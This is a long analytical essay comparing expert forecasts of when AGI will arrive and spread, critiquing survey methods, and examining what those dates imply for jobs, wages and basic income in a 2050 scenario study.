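Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is more useful to a scenario writer because Scott Alexander separates when AGI arrives from when it is widely used. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within three years of AGI's arrival, and a 50% chance within ten.

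Adding the two medians gives about 2044 as the year when AI would be doing half of all knowledge work. Work/Technology 2050 makes a similar but stronger assumption, that AGI will be in general use across all applications in 2050. Alexander compares AI to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. He expects AI to spread faster because its early adoption has been faster in nearly every way.

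### Researchers who doubt that present methods are enough

Many researchers doubt that present methods are enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 26% thought present methods might be enough, and 19% thought they were enough.

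In the same poll, 66% of respondents said AGI already exists or expected it within five years (22% said it already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years). At least 18% must also be among the 52% who said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, since the two shares add up to 118%. About 19 people therefore believe both that AGI needs such a breakthrough and that it is here or will be by 2031. Perhaps they expect the breakthrough soon, or think it has already happened.

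The poll is small, and Playtech doesn't say how Cybernews chose the 103 respondents. It is decent evidence that researchers disagree about methods, but poor evidence of what share of the profession takes each side.

Alexander lists more specific reasons why AGI might come late. AI might improve more slowly near the top of the human range, because there is less expert work to learn from. It might lack a proper way to keep learning on the job, and written notes might not make up for that. A shortage of computing power, which he expects around 2028, might slow research more than the trends suggest. He still keeps his median at 2034. He leaves a 25% chance for dates after 2045 for different reasons, mainly that he might be fundamentally wrong about everything, and partly that some smart people think such late dates are possible.

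The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that Fazl Barez, who works on AI safety at Oxford, also rejected the dates in AI 2027. He considers it an open question how far away such dangerous systems are, and gave no date of his own. Sceptics often give no date, which makes their views hard to include in surveys and other comparisons of forecast dates.

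The recent estimates look like this side by side:

| Who | When they answered | What has to exist | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines that could do every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Agreement that AI outperforms top professionals in every desk job | About 2057 |
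| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system that passes a set of demanding tests | November 2030 |
| Cybernews respondents | October 2026 | AI as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of tasks | 2029–2031 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that could automate all white-collar work | Around the start of 2028, without a slowdown |

### How much probability does a set of AGI scenarios leave out?

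The June 2026 panel makes it possible to put a number on the assumption in Work/Technology 2050. The median expert gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it comes, a 50% chance of coming by 2050:

chance of AGI by 2050 ≈ 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

On these figures, there is a 40% chance that AGI comes between 2050 and 2100 and a 20% chance that it doesn't come this century. A set of scenarios that all contain AGI by 2050 therefore leaves out about 60% of the probability. The study's own scenarios leave out about 80%, because AGI appears in the 2030s in all of them and the chance of AGI by 2039 is 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%.

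Combining medians in this way is approximate, because the person with the median probability may not be the person with the median year. Imagine a panel of three:

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | Median year if it comes | By 2050 if it comes | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 2070 | 25% | 20% |
| Ben | 95% | 2050 | 50% | 47.5% |
| Carla | 40% | 2040 | 70% | 28% |

The median probability is 80% and the median year is 2050, as in the real panel, but the median chance of AGI by 2050 is only 28%. The shortcut works much better if the people who think AGI is most likely also expect it earliest, which seems plausible. "Roughly 40%" is a fair summary, but a figure such as 43% for the superforecasters would be more precise than the method allows.

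The definition of AGI matters too, because the remaining 60% includes futures in which AI meets the Millennium Project's looser definition by 2050 but still can't match the best professionals in a few occupations. But the study also assumes that AGI is in general use by 2050, which is less likely than AGI merely existing by then.

By other estimates, such a set leaves out less of the probability. The AI Impacts respondents give even odds of HLMI by 2042, which puts the omitted share below one half. Alexander gives AGI a 75% chance by 2045, which puts it below a quarter. The superforecasters' answers in 2022, by contrast, implied that the set would leave out nearly 80%. A team writing today would have much better grounds for putting AGI in most of its scenarios than the Millennium Project had in 2019, but even Alexander's dates leave enough probability of no AGI to justify one scenario without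 it.

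## Why do expert dates differ, and how far can they be trusted?

Expert dates spread over 70 years partly because experts disagree about AI, and partly because surveys differ in how they word questions, whom they ask and how they combine thousands of answers into one year. The AI Impacts surveys show the effect of wording best, because the same pool of researchers expects machines to be able to do every task by the 2040s but not every occupation until around 2100.

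### Tasks and occupations

The two questions are nearly the same. In 2023, Grace and colleagues told people answering either question to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They assigned the questions at random, so the gap between the answers is unlikely to come from differences between the two groups.

The team can't explain the gap, which was more than 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023 alike, but it suggests some possible causes:

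1. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
2. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious.
3. People may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
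4. People may have answered about adoption in spite of the instructions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lends some support to the last explanation. It describes the date for occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, even though respondents were told to disregard deployment. If specialists in AGI forecasts read the question that way, a researcher filling in a long questionnaire could easily do the same.

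People may also give later dates when they picture something specific. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task within 24 years, but expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. These answers are odd together, though they don't strictly contradict each other, since machines that outperform people at every task could still fail at a problem no person has solved.

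Forecasts even depend on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. Half the respondents gave a year for a stated probability, and the other half gave a probability for a stated year. On the question about tasks, answers in the first format implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while answers in the second implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

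The organisers then have to combine the answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data. He pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, and for each year took the median probability instead of the average. He also slightly changed the method of fitting curves to individual answers.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
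|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published survey has 2116 where his recalculation has 2110.)

So the same answers can support 2047, 2073 or 2110. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the average, and he recommends quoting a range instead of any single year. A single year is especially misleading for occupations. He found that one large group of researchers gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 while another gave probabilities near 100%, so an average describes almost nobody. He also found that others had reported the date for tasks far more often than the one for occupations, so a scenario writer who relies on press coverage will mostly see the earlier date.

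### Who answers, and who else they can see

About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part, which is normal for a large survey of specialists. The team found no sign that those who didn't respond would have changed the results much. It also checked whether the dates jumped that year because the survey invited authors from four more venues. Respondents from the two original conferences held very similar views to everyone else, so the jump looks like a real change of mind. Background made more difference than venue. Researchers who had studied for their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the rest.

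A bigger worry is that, as the survey team itself suspects, too few people from the leading AI companies took part. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked staff at Anthropic and American adults the same questions. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers thought this about their own jobs.

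The comparison doesn't show which group is right, or how far Anthropic's staff differ from academic researchers, who probably fall somewhere in between. The staff see unreleased models and use AI all day, but people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply for a job there. The Forecasting Research Institute found a much smaller divide on its panel in 2025. Computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry gave significantly different answers in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not far above the 20 or so expected by chance. However, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading companies.

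Self-selection is probably stronger in a Delphi study such as the Millennium Project's, and the participants also influence each other. Suppose five participants initially expect AGI in 2035, 2040, 2050, 2070 and 2090. They see the median, 2050, and each moves halfway towards it. The spread shrinks from 55 years to 27.5, so the panel looks more united even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

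It is less clear how strong this pull is in practice. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Delphi in which 272 experts judged the risks of AI over three rounds in late 2025. They rated each risk anonymously and read each other's reasoning between rounds. When asked for their top three concerns, only 26.8% named the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. And in the 2022 forecasting tournament, after four months of argument, experts were more than twice as confident as superforecasters that AGI would exist by 2050. Seeing other people's answers evidently doesn't force agreement. Organisers can show how much it contributes to agreement by publishing the first answers next to the final ones.

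### Two criticisms of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel ran into other problems with the first survey, in the summer of 2025. Panellists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow one, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It could also resolve most customer complaints, book a family's week-long holiday and make a three-minute song as good as a major label's.

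A critic objected that November that the slowest of the three options was already close to AGI, so panellists who expected AI to stall had nothing to choose. The critic added that reading the options might have changed people's idea of what "slow" means. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to pick the best match, so those who expected a stall could still choose "slow". The author also said that more options would have lengthened an already long survey, that other questions covered a wider range, and that some people had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened.

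The slow scenario now looks too slow on software. In METR's February 2026 tests, the best models completed 12-hour tasks about half the time, although test tasks are tidier than freelance jobs. The scenario's household robots are still a long way off. The complaint about the design holds regardless, because panellists who expected a stall had to give the same answer as those who expected steady improvement.

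The other criticism was that the institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% chance of that scenario. It had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each one was.

A panellist might see a 60% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 40% chance that nobody will. She might answer 60%, the average share across the two outcomes, or 100%, the share in the likelier one. A colleague who is sure that 60% will choose "rapid" also answers 60%. If everybody gives an average, the result is the probability that a panellist picked at random will choose "rapid", not the probability that progress will be rapid.

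The institute defended this kind of question because answers about the panel's later verdict can be scored even when no objective test exists. But it accepted that it had described the results wrongly, and by early December 2025 it had corrected its report and public summary. It avoided the confusion in its 2026 question about AGI by asking for a probability.

Nobody knows how much such details shift a date for AGI. In the most extreme case that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. Dates should vary far less, because tiny probabilities are unusually easy to distort. Organisers can measure the effect only by asking comparable groups in different ways. AI Impacts does this and is criticised for contradictory results. Answers to a survey that uses only one version of the question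 may depend just as much on how it is put, without anyone noticing.

### Does automating AI research speed it up?

Even with better questions, experts would still disagree about what happens when AI can do AI research. Small differences of opinion on this point produce large differences in dates. Suppose AGI is 20 years away at today's pace of research. If AI doubles that pace now and has no further effect, AGI takes 10 years. If the pace instead rises steadily, doubling every two years because each improvement helps produce the next, AGI takes about six.

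In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the probability that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18% (apparently the superforecasters', since the specialists started higher).

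The report gives two reasons for doubt. Researchers have to work towards vague goals, and testing whether a new algorithm improves a model can take a long time, even if AI writes the code in a minute.

AI researchers have been undecided for years about whether AI that does nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. When Grace and colleagues asked them in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median answer was "about even chance" each time, even though the forecast date for machines doing every task moved 14 years earlier over the same period. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, according to Playtech, 26% said AI could already improve itself in this way, 21% expected it within two years and 35% in three to 25 years.

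Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question the evidence that AI is close to doing research. Most tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI has improved very quickly on those. They see a "growing chasm" on open-ended work. In their first trials, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials with newer models.

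By contrast, METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier supports earlier dates. Both findings could be right, since AI might double the speed of a research team long before it can write a good paper by itself. The doubling is enough to bring dates forward by years, but it doesn't show that the pace will keep doubling, which would have to happen for the earliest dates to be right.

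### Capability or organisational change

Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take self-improving AI seriously enough to test for it. But they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than the quality of the models will. Two of them made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

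Their example is medicine. A new drug has to go through clinical trials, which take years, so superintelligence may not cure nearly every disease as quickly as some people expect. If, to use invented numbers, a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve, AI that cuts discovery to a month reduces the total from 12 years to a little over eight. A model that makes discovery ten times faster again saves only another few weeks. Nearly all the remaining delay is then in the trials, so only changing how they work will help much.

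This argument is strong because it holds even if the forecasts about capability are right. Kapoor and colleagues also don't treat the delay as fixed. They criticise people who point to clinical trials without asking whether simulation or different rules could make testing faster. The date when AGI comes into general use would then depend partly on what governments and employers decide.

Those who expect rapid change reply that the most important use of AI may need hardly any adoption. A company can automate its own research without asking a regulator, a hospital or an accountant, which is how the company in AI 2027 reaches superintelligence before most of the economy has adjusted. They also argue that capable AI can work on the obstacles, by designing better trials or redesigning a firm's procedures, and that new firms built around AI can take customers from old ones that refuse to change.

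Economists seem closer to Kapoor and colleagues, at least for the next few years. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey that included 69 economists. They gave a 14% chance to a rapid-progress scenario in which, by 2030, AI can do years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive. Even in that scenario, they expected 59.3% of working-age Americans to be working or looking for work in 2030, compared with about 61.9% now. That would be a serious fall, but a much smaller one than we would expect if firms put such AI to work as soon as it existed.

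The two sides are partly dating different events. The point about companies automating their own research bears mainly on when AGI arrives, and the clinical trials bear mainly on when it comes into general use. If AGI arrives in 2030 and takes 20 years to spread, as the personal computer did, it will be in general use by 2050, as Work/Technology 2050 assumes. If it arrives in 2045 and spreads at the same speed, it will be in general use around 2065. The argument that organisations change slowly therefore seriously weakens the study's assumption only if the early arrival dates are wrong.

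### What 18 months of forecasts show

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared recent forecasts with what had happened. He reviewed an article he had published in March 2025 and his answers on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel that August, alongside forecasts by other panellists, AI researchers, company leaders and AI 2027.

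| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours long by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
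| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. Of Todd's own panel forecasts, three had outcomes within the range he gave, and two missed because he expected too little progress. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous maths problem by the end of 2027.

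He explains some of his mistakes. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he assumed that the pace would settle about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

The verdict on forecasters depends on which forecasts are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The missed predictions are mostly by leaders of AI companies, the one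 group that Todd also found too optimistic, so this record conflicts less with his results than it may seem to. However, five predictions is a tiny sample, and it is skewed because predictions become prominent by being bold.

Todd's comparisons aren't independent either. Better models raise scores in both mathematics and programming, and they bring in more revenue. The six surprises were all in the same direction, but they may have one cause. Six unrelated surprises would be stronger evidence that forecasters generally expect progress later than it arrives.

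How far recent results should move a date in the 2050s depends on whether the faster pace of progress will last. Suppose a forecaster expected AGI in 25 years, and the first 18 months brought three years' worth of progress. If the pace then returns to what she expected, AGI arrives 18 months early. If it stays twice as fast, the remaining 22 years of work take 11, and AGI arrives 12.5 years early. The first 18 months of results are the same in both cases. Which case follows depends on future money, chips and ideas, which no score from 2026 can measure.

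Forecasters don't seem to derive their distant dates from their near ones. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents to surveys by Grace and colleagues moved their dates for 32 specific tasks by an average of only one year, but moved their date for machines doing every task by 13 years. Good short-term forecasts would therefore be weak evidence for someone's AGI date, and bad ones don't refute it. For example, the researchers whose mathematics forecast was off by 28 years might still be right about nursing.

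The errors are still a good reason to distrust anyone who argues that progress must be too slow for AGI in the 2030s. They are much weaker evidence about when AGI would be in general use. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Revenue and the share of work done with AI are the closest measures of adoption, but a rise to 5.7% of work tasks mostly reflects use by the people and firms that found AI easiest to use.

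## How does the assumed date change conclusions about jobs, wages and basic income?

An earlier date for AGI brings any fall in wages forward and leaves governments less time to prepare for it. Work/Technology 2050 can't show the size of this effect, because AGI arrives in the same decade in all its scenarios. In one economic model that varies the date, wages collapse after about three years, within 20 years or never, depending on the scenario. Economists who made forecasts for both slower and faster AI progress expect much milder effects.

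### Six billion workers in three futures

The Millennium Project gives each scenario a workforce of 6 billion people in 2050 and divides it up like this:

| Scenario | Employed | Self-employed | Informal economy | Unemployed or in transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Mixed Bag | 2 billion | 2 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Turmoil | 1 billion | 1 billion | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| If Humans Were Free | 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion, moving into self-employment |

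AGI develops fast in both Turmoil and If Humans Were Free, yet 2 billion people are employed or self-employed in Turmoil and 4 billion in If Humans Were Free. In the stories, this difference comes from policy. Governments in If Humans Were Free work out how to pay for a basic income before they need it, while those in Turmoil have no plan.

A Mixed Bag, the business-as-usual scenario, has patchy basic income schemes, but it also has 4 billion people in work, so the number of jobs alone gives no reason to prefer the near-utopia.

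The employment figures are part of the storytelling. They are all whole billions, and the scenarios contain no calculation behind them. The narrators compare them with the roughly 3 billion people they say were employed in the early 21st century, and conclude that technology created at least as many jobs as it replaced in the two better scenarios and fewer in Turmoil.

This comparison doesn't work, because the 3 billion must include informal workers, whom the narrators leave out of their totals for 2050. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, counted about 3.3 billion people in work in 2018, some 2 billion of them informally. If we count informal workers in both years, 4 billion people are working in Turmoil, about a billion more than at the start of the century. Turmoil is still bleak, since many of them are subsistence farmers with little hope of anything better.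 But its problem is largely bad work, which is hard to see from the headline figure of 2 billion.

Worldwide unemployment in Turmoil also passes 15–20% in the early 2020s, about a decade before AGI exists.

### The panel's unemployment forecasts

According to Daheim and Wintermann, experts in the study's first Delphi survey on average expected global unemployment to rise from about 6% to 11% in 2020, 16% in 2030, 20% in 2040 and 24% in 2050, if social and economic systems stayed much as they were. The two better scenarios are below the 2050 estimate, with one worker in six unemployed or in transition, and Turmoil is above it, with one in three.

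The estimate for 2020 was much too high. The ILO puts global unemployment that year at about 6.5%, and the pandemic explains the rise from the year before. The condition attached to the question doesn't explain the error, since no large country had replaced its economic system by 2020. By 2024 the unemployment rate had fallen to about 5%, so it would have to triple in six years for the 2030 estimate to come true.

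Respondents who knew more about AI and technology did worse, with an average of 14% for 2020. Respondents with more forecasting experience also gave higher figures for 2050 than those with less, 27% against 21%. The one result available so far is evidence against the higher numbers, though a reader in 2016 could easily have believed them because the more knowledgeable and experienced respondents gave them.

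The bad five-year forecast suggests that the panel expected technology to affect jobs sooner than it did, but it doesn't refute a 35-year forecast, especially as the AI of 2020 could do so little. More recent forecasters have mostly expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did. Both mistakes are easy to make if AI improves quickly and firms adopt it slowly.

The estimates are also weak evidence about AGI, because the panel didn't rate general AI separately as a cause of technological unemployment. On a scale from 0 to 10, robotics came first with 7.5 and AI got 6.8.

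The Millennium Project states in its 2019 draft that a growing number of AI experts think half the world could be unemployed by 2050 if systems stay the same. That is about twice the average estimate from its own panel. Some panellists expected 50% unemployment, or even that almost nobody would have a job, but these were extreme estimates.

### Does general AI lead to a basic income?

Kuusi and Heinonen find two ideas behind all three scenarios. The first is that AGI will be in general use by about 2050. The second is that countries shouldn't cut themselves off from each other in using AI, because uneven progress could cause uncontrolled migration. They say that together these ideas make a basic income, introduced worldwide, the most prominent policy in the scenarios.

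The argument from AGI to basic income also needs the premise that AGI will leave many people unable to earn a living. A Mixed Bag offers some support for this, since unemployment in the scenario rises again once AGI outpaces retraining, and governments come under pressure to guarantee incomes. By 2050, however, AGI is widespread but basic income is not, and two thirds of the workforce are employed or self-employed. If that outcome is possible, basic income doesn't follow from AGI alone.

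The case for a basic income depends on whether people lose their earnings, not on whether AGI has arrived. In *If Humans Were Free*, people start lobbying for one in the 2020s, when narrow AI and robots are already replacing workers. A basic income is also only one possible remedy for lost earnings. In *A Mixed Bag*, some lorry drivers buy shares in the driverless lorries that replace them and live off the proceeds.

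The argument about migration is better. In A Mixed Bag, people move to countries with secure basic incomes, where they must wait three years to qualify and come into conflict with the locals in the meantime. This is a good reason for countries that pay a basic income to coordinate, but it doesn't show that they should pay one.

The date of AGI matters more for how to pay for a basic income. In both of the better scenarios, most governments can't afford one until the mid-2030s, when new technology has lowered the cost of living and raised their revenue. In the American example from If Humans Were Free, Congress fails in 2025 to pass a 35% flat tax that would pay each person $20,000 a year, because the payments would total about $6.7 trillion, as much as the entire federal budget. It passes a revised version in the early 2030s, as living costs start to fall.

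Part of the savings comes from AGI making cities cheaper to run. So if narrow AI replaced many workers in the 2030s but AGI arrived only in the 2060s, governments would have to pay for basic incomes long before those savings appeared.

The narrator of that scenario also lists where the new money comes from, averaged across countries. Closing tax havens provides 20% and value-added tax 12%. Taxes on robots, on fortunes made from new technology, and on carbon and other pollution bring in 11% each, and several smaller sources make up the rest. Only the robots and the new fortunes, 22% together, depend directly on advanced technology. Most of the other taxes could start tomorrow. (The carbon money is a doubtful item, since the narrator says elsewhere that carbon taxes raise almost nothing by 2050.)

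The narrator estimates that the average income a person needs worldwide is just under $10,000 a year. Paying that as a basic income to 7 billion adults would cost about $70 trillion a year, nearly two thirds of world output in 2024. If the world economy grew by 3% a year until 2050, the cost would still be around 30% of output. A worldwide basic income would therefore need either very high taxes or the much faster growth people hope AGI will bring.

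### How the panels rated basic income

The expert panels that rated the study's proposed actions were only moderately keen. Kuusi and Heinonen compare three measures on basic income with three that they connect with the shift to AGI:

| Measure | Panel | Average effectiveness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a national basic income once it is financially sustainable | Business and labour | 6.8 |
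| Work out whether various taxes could pay for a basic income | Government | 6.7 |
| Coordinate internationally before introducing it | Government | 6.3 |
| Make films, games and music with positive stories about augmented humans | Culture | 7.2 |
| Develop international standards for the move from ANI to AGI | Science and technology | 7.1 |
| Study how to prevent conflict between augmented and other people | Government | 7.0 |

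Preparing for human-level AI reportedly scored higher than basic income, but in the original English, only the proposal for international standards is clearly about AGI.

The ratings aren't quite comparable either. Some are on a scale of 1 to 10 and others were on a scale of 1 to 5, which Kuusi and Heinonen converted by doubling. Doubling turns a 3, the midpoint of the shorter scale, into a 6, but the midpoint of the longer scale is 5.5. A conversion that matched both ends of the scales would give about 6.9 where doubling gives 7.2. The gaps between the ratings are so small that the conversion method could account for much of them.

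Only the government panel rated measures from both groups, but the measure classed as its AGI measure is the one about conflict with augmented people. So no panel rated both a basic income and a measure that was about AGI.

The panels gave their highest rating, 8.4, to having schools concentrate on creativity, critical thinking, ethics and similar skills. International coordination got the lowest rating of the six measures in the table, although a worldwide basic income would need it most. This may be because panellists largely agreed in their written comments that countries should run experiments first and coordinate afterwards.

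One panellist thought that ten years of experiments would allow countries to move to workable forms of basic income over the following two decades, finishing around 2050. In the scenarios, AGI arrives in the 2030s, so many people would have to wait years for the payments. If AGI arrived in 2060 instead, basic income would be in place about ten years beforehand.

It's also unclear how much we can learn from today's basic income experiments. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month whether or not they found work. Early results showed almost no difference in employment between recipients and a control group on ordinary benefits. However, 55% of recipients described their health as good or very good, compared with 46% of the control group, and fewer reported stress. The final evaluation in 2020 found that recipients worked about six more days a year,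 though a change in the benefit rules made this hard to interpret.

In the scenario "If Humans Were Free," basic income trials show that people use the money to earn more. Kuusi and Heinonen don't think the Finnish trial's results undermine the scenario, because the control group had a safety net too. That argument is reasonable, but the Finnish participants were looking for work in an economy that still had plenty of it, and AGI might change that.

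### A model in which wages depend on a race

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built a mathematical model in which the date of AGI can change while everything else stays the same. They define AGI as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. The model works like this:

1. All work consists of small tasks, ranked by how much computation they require. In accounting, adding up receipts would rank low and sensing that a client is hiding something would rank high.
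2. Machines can do every task up to a certain point in the ranking. This point moves up as computing power grows, and only people can do the tasks above it.
3. The economy needs all the tasks, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. As long as machines are plentiful and people are scarce, the remaining human tasks are a bottleneck and pay well.
4. People save part of their income, which pays for more machines, or "capital" in the language of economics.
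5. Automation pushes workers into fewer and fewer tasks, which tends to lower wages. More capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, which raises them. The wage depends on which of these happens faster.

With the paper's main parameter values, and as long as labour is scarce, output is

Y = 0.5 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L)

where a is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital and L is labour, which stays at 1. The wage is the amount that a little more labour would add to output. The model starts with 61% of tasks automated and capital of 4.6. The other rows below apply the same equations to different values:

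| Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.40 |
| 75% | 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| 75% | 9.2 | 4.0 | 2.04 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 5.1 | 0.50 |

If machines learn more tasks but nobody builds more machines, output rises and wages fall by a third. If capital doubles at the same time, wages rise by nearly half. Once machines can do everything, a worker is worth no more than an equivalent machine. The wage drops to 0.50, some 64% below where it started, and extra capital can't raise it. (The equation above no longer applies in the last row, because people and machines are now doing the same tasks.)

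Korinek and Suh took their dates for AGI from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had suggested that it might be five to 20 years away. They simulated four cases:

| When machines can do every task | What happens to wages | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Takes off soonest |
| In 20 years | Rise a little, then collapse before year 20 | Settles at 18% a year |
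| Never, with 1% of the remaining tasks automated each year | Keep rising | About 2% a year |
| Never, but a large share of tasks is automated very quickly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 | Uneven |

In this model, a later date for AGI delays the collapse in wages but doesn't prevent it. Workers have more years of good pay if AGI takes 20 years instead of five, but they end up with the same wage.

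A supply of human tasks that never runs out can prevent the collapse if automation isn't too fast. With the paper's values, wages can grow indefinitely if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate, saving can't keep up and wages fall to the same floor, even though some tasks always remain for people. A study limited to whether AGI arrives by 2050 would miss this case.

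Wages are not guaranteed to keep rising without AGI either. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, with a 10% share in production, wages under business as usual peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25. But if AI also speeds up technological progress, wages can rise again after AGI. In the example above, everything would have to become 2.8 times as productive for wages to return to their starting level.

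The model has important limits. It assumes that firms use machines as soon as the machines can do a task, so there is no delay between arrival and general use. It also assumes that everyone always has a job, so it can predict changes in pay but not in unemployment. Finally, a single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital, so it gets richer even as its wages collapse. Most real households own little capital and would not have that income to offset their lost wages.

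A basic income could help make up for lost wages. Korinek's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides from a talk at the Joint Vienna Institute, proposes using part of the extra output to compensate workers. How much is needed depends on the date. Restoring the starting wage would take 32% of output if full automation comes before capital has grown at all, but 18% if capital has doubled by then. An early AGI would therefore require the largest share initially, though growth of 18% a year would then halve that share about every four years.

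Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He separates work that is essential for growth from work that the economy could grow without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the essential work, while people may keep some of the rest. Wages approach the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. If a computer that costs $5,000 a year to run can do an accountant's job, no firm has a reason to pay the accountant much more than that. Workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

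Restrepo's result is about the long run and gives no date. In his model, some jobs may remain for good while the share of income they provide shrinks toward zero. This weakens the common reassurance that people will be fine as long as some jobs remain.

### What economists and forecasters expect by 2050

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the survey of 69 economists that found only a modest fall in American employment by 2030. It also covers 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

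If progress is rapid, AI would be close to AGI by 2030. It would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks and be as cheap and reliable as they are, although firms might not be using it yet.

The table shows the economists' median forecasts for 2050. The growth figures for slow and moderate progress come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, and the participation rate for moderate progress comes from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

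| Forecast for 2050 | Slow progress by 2030 | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 6% | 6% |
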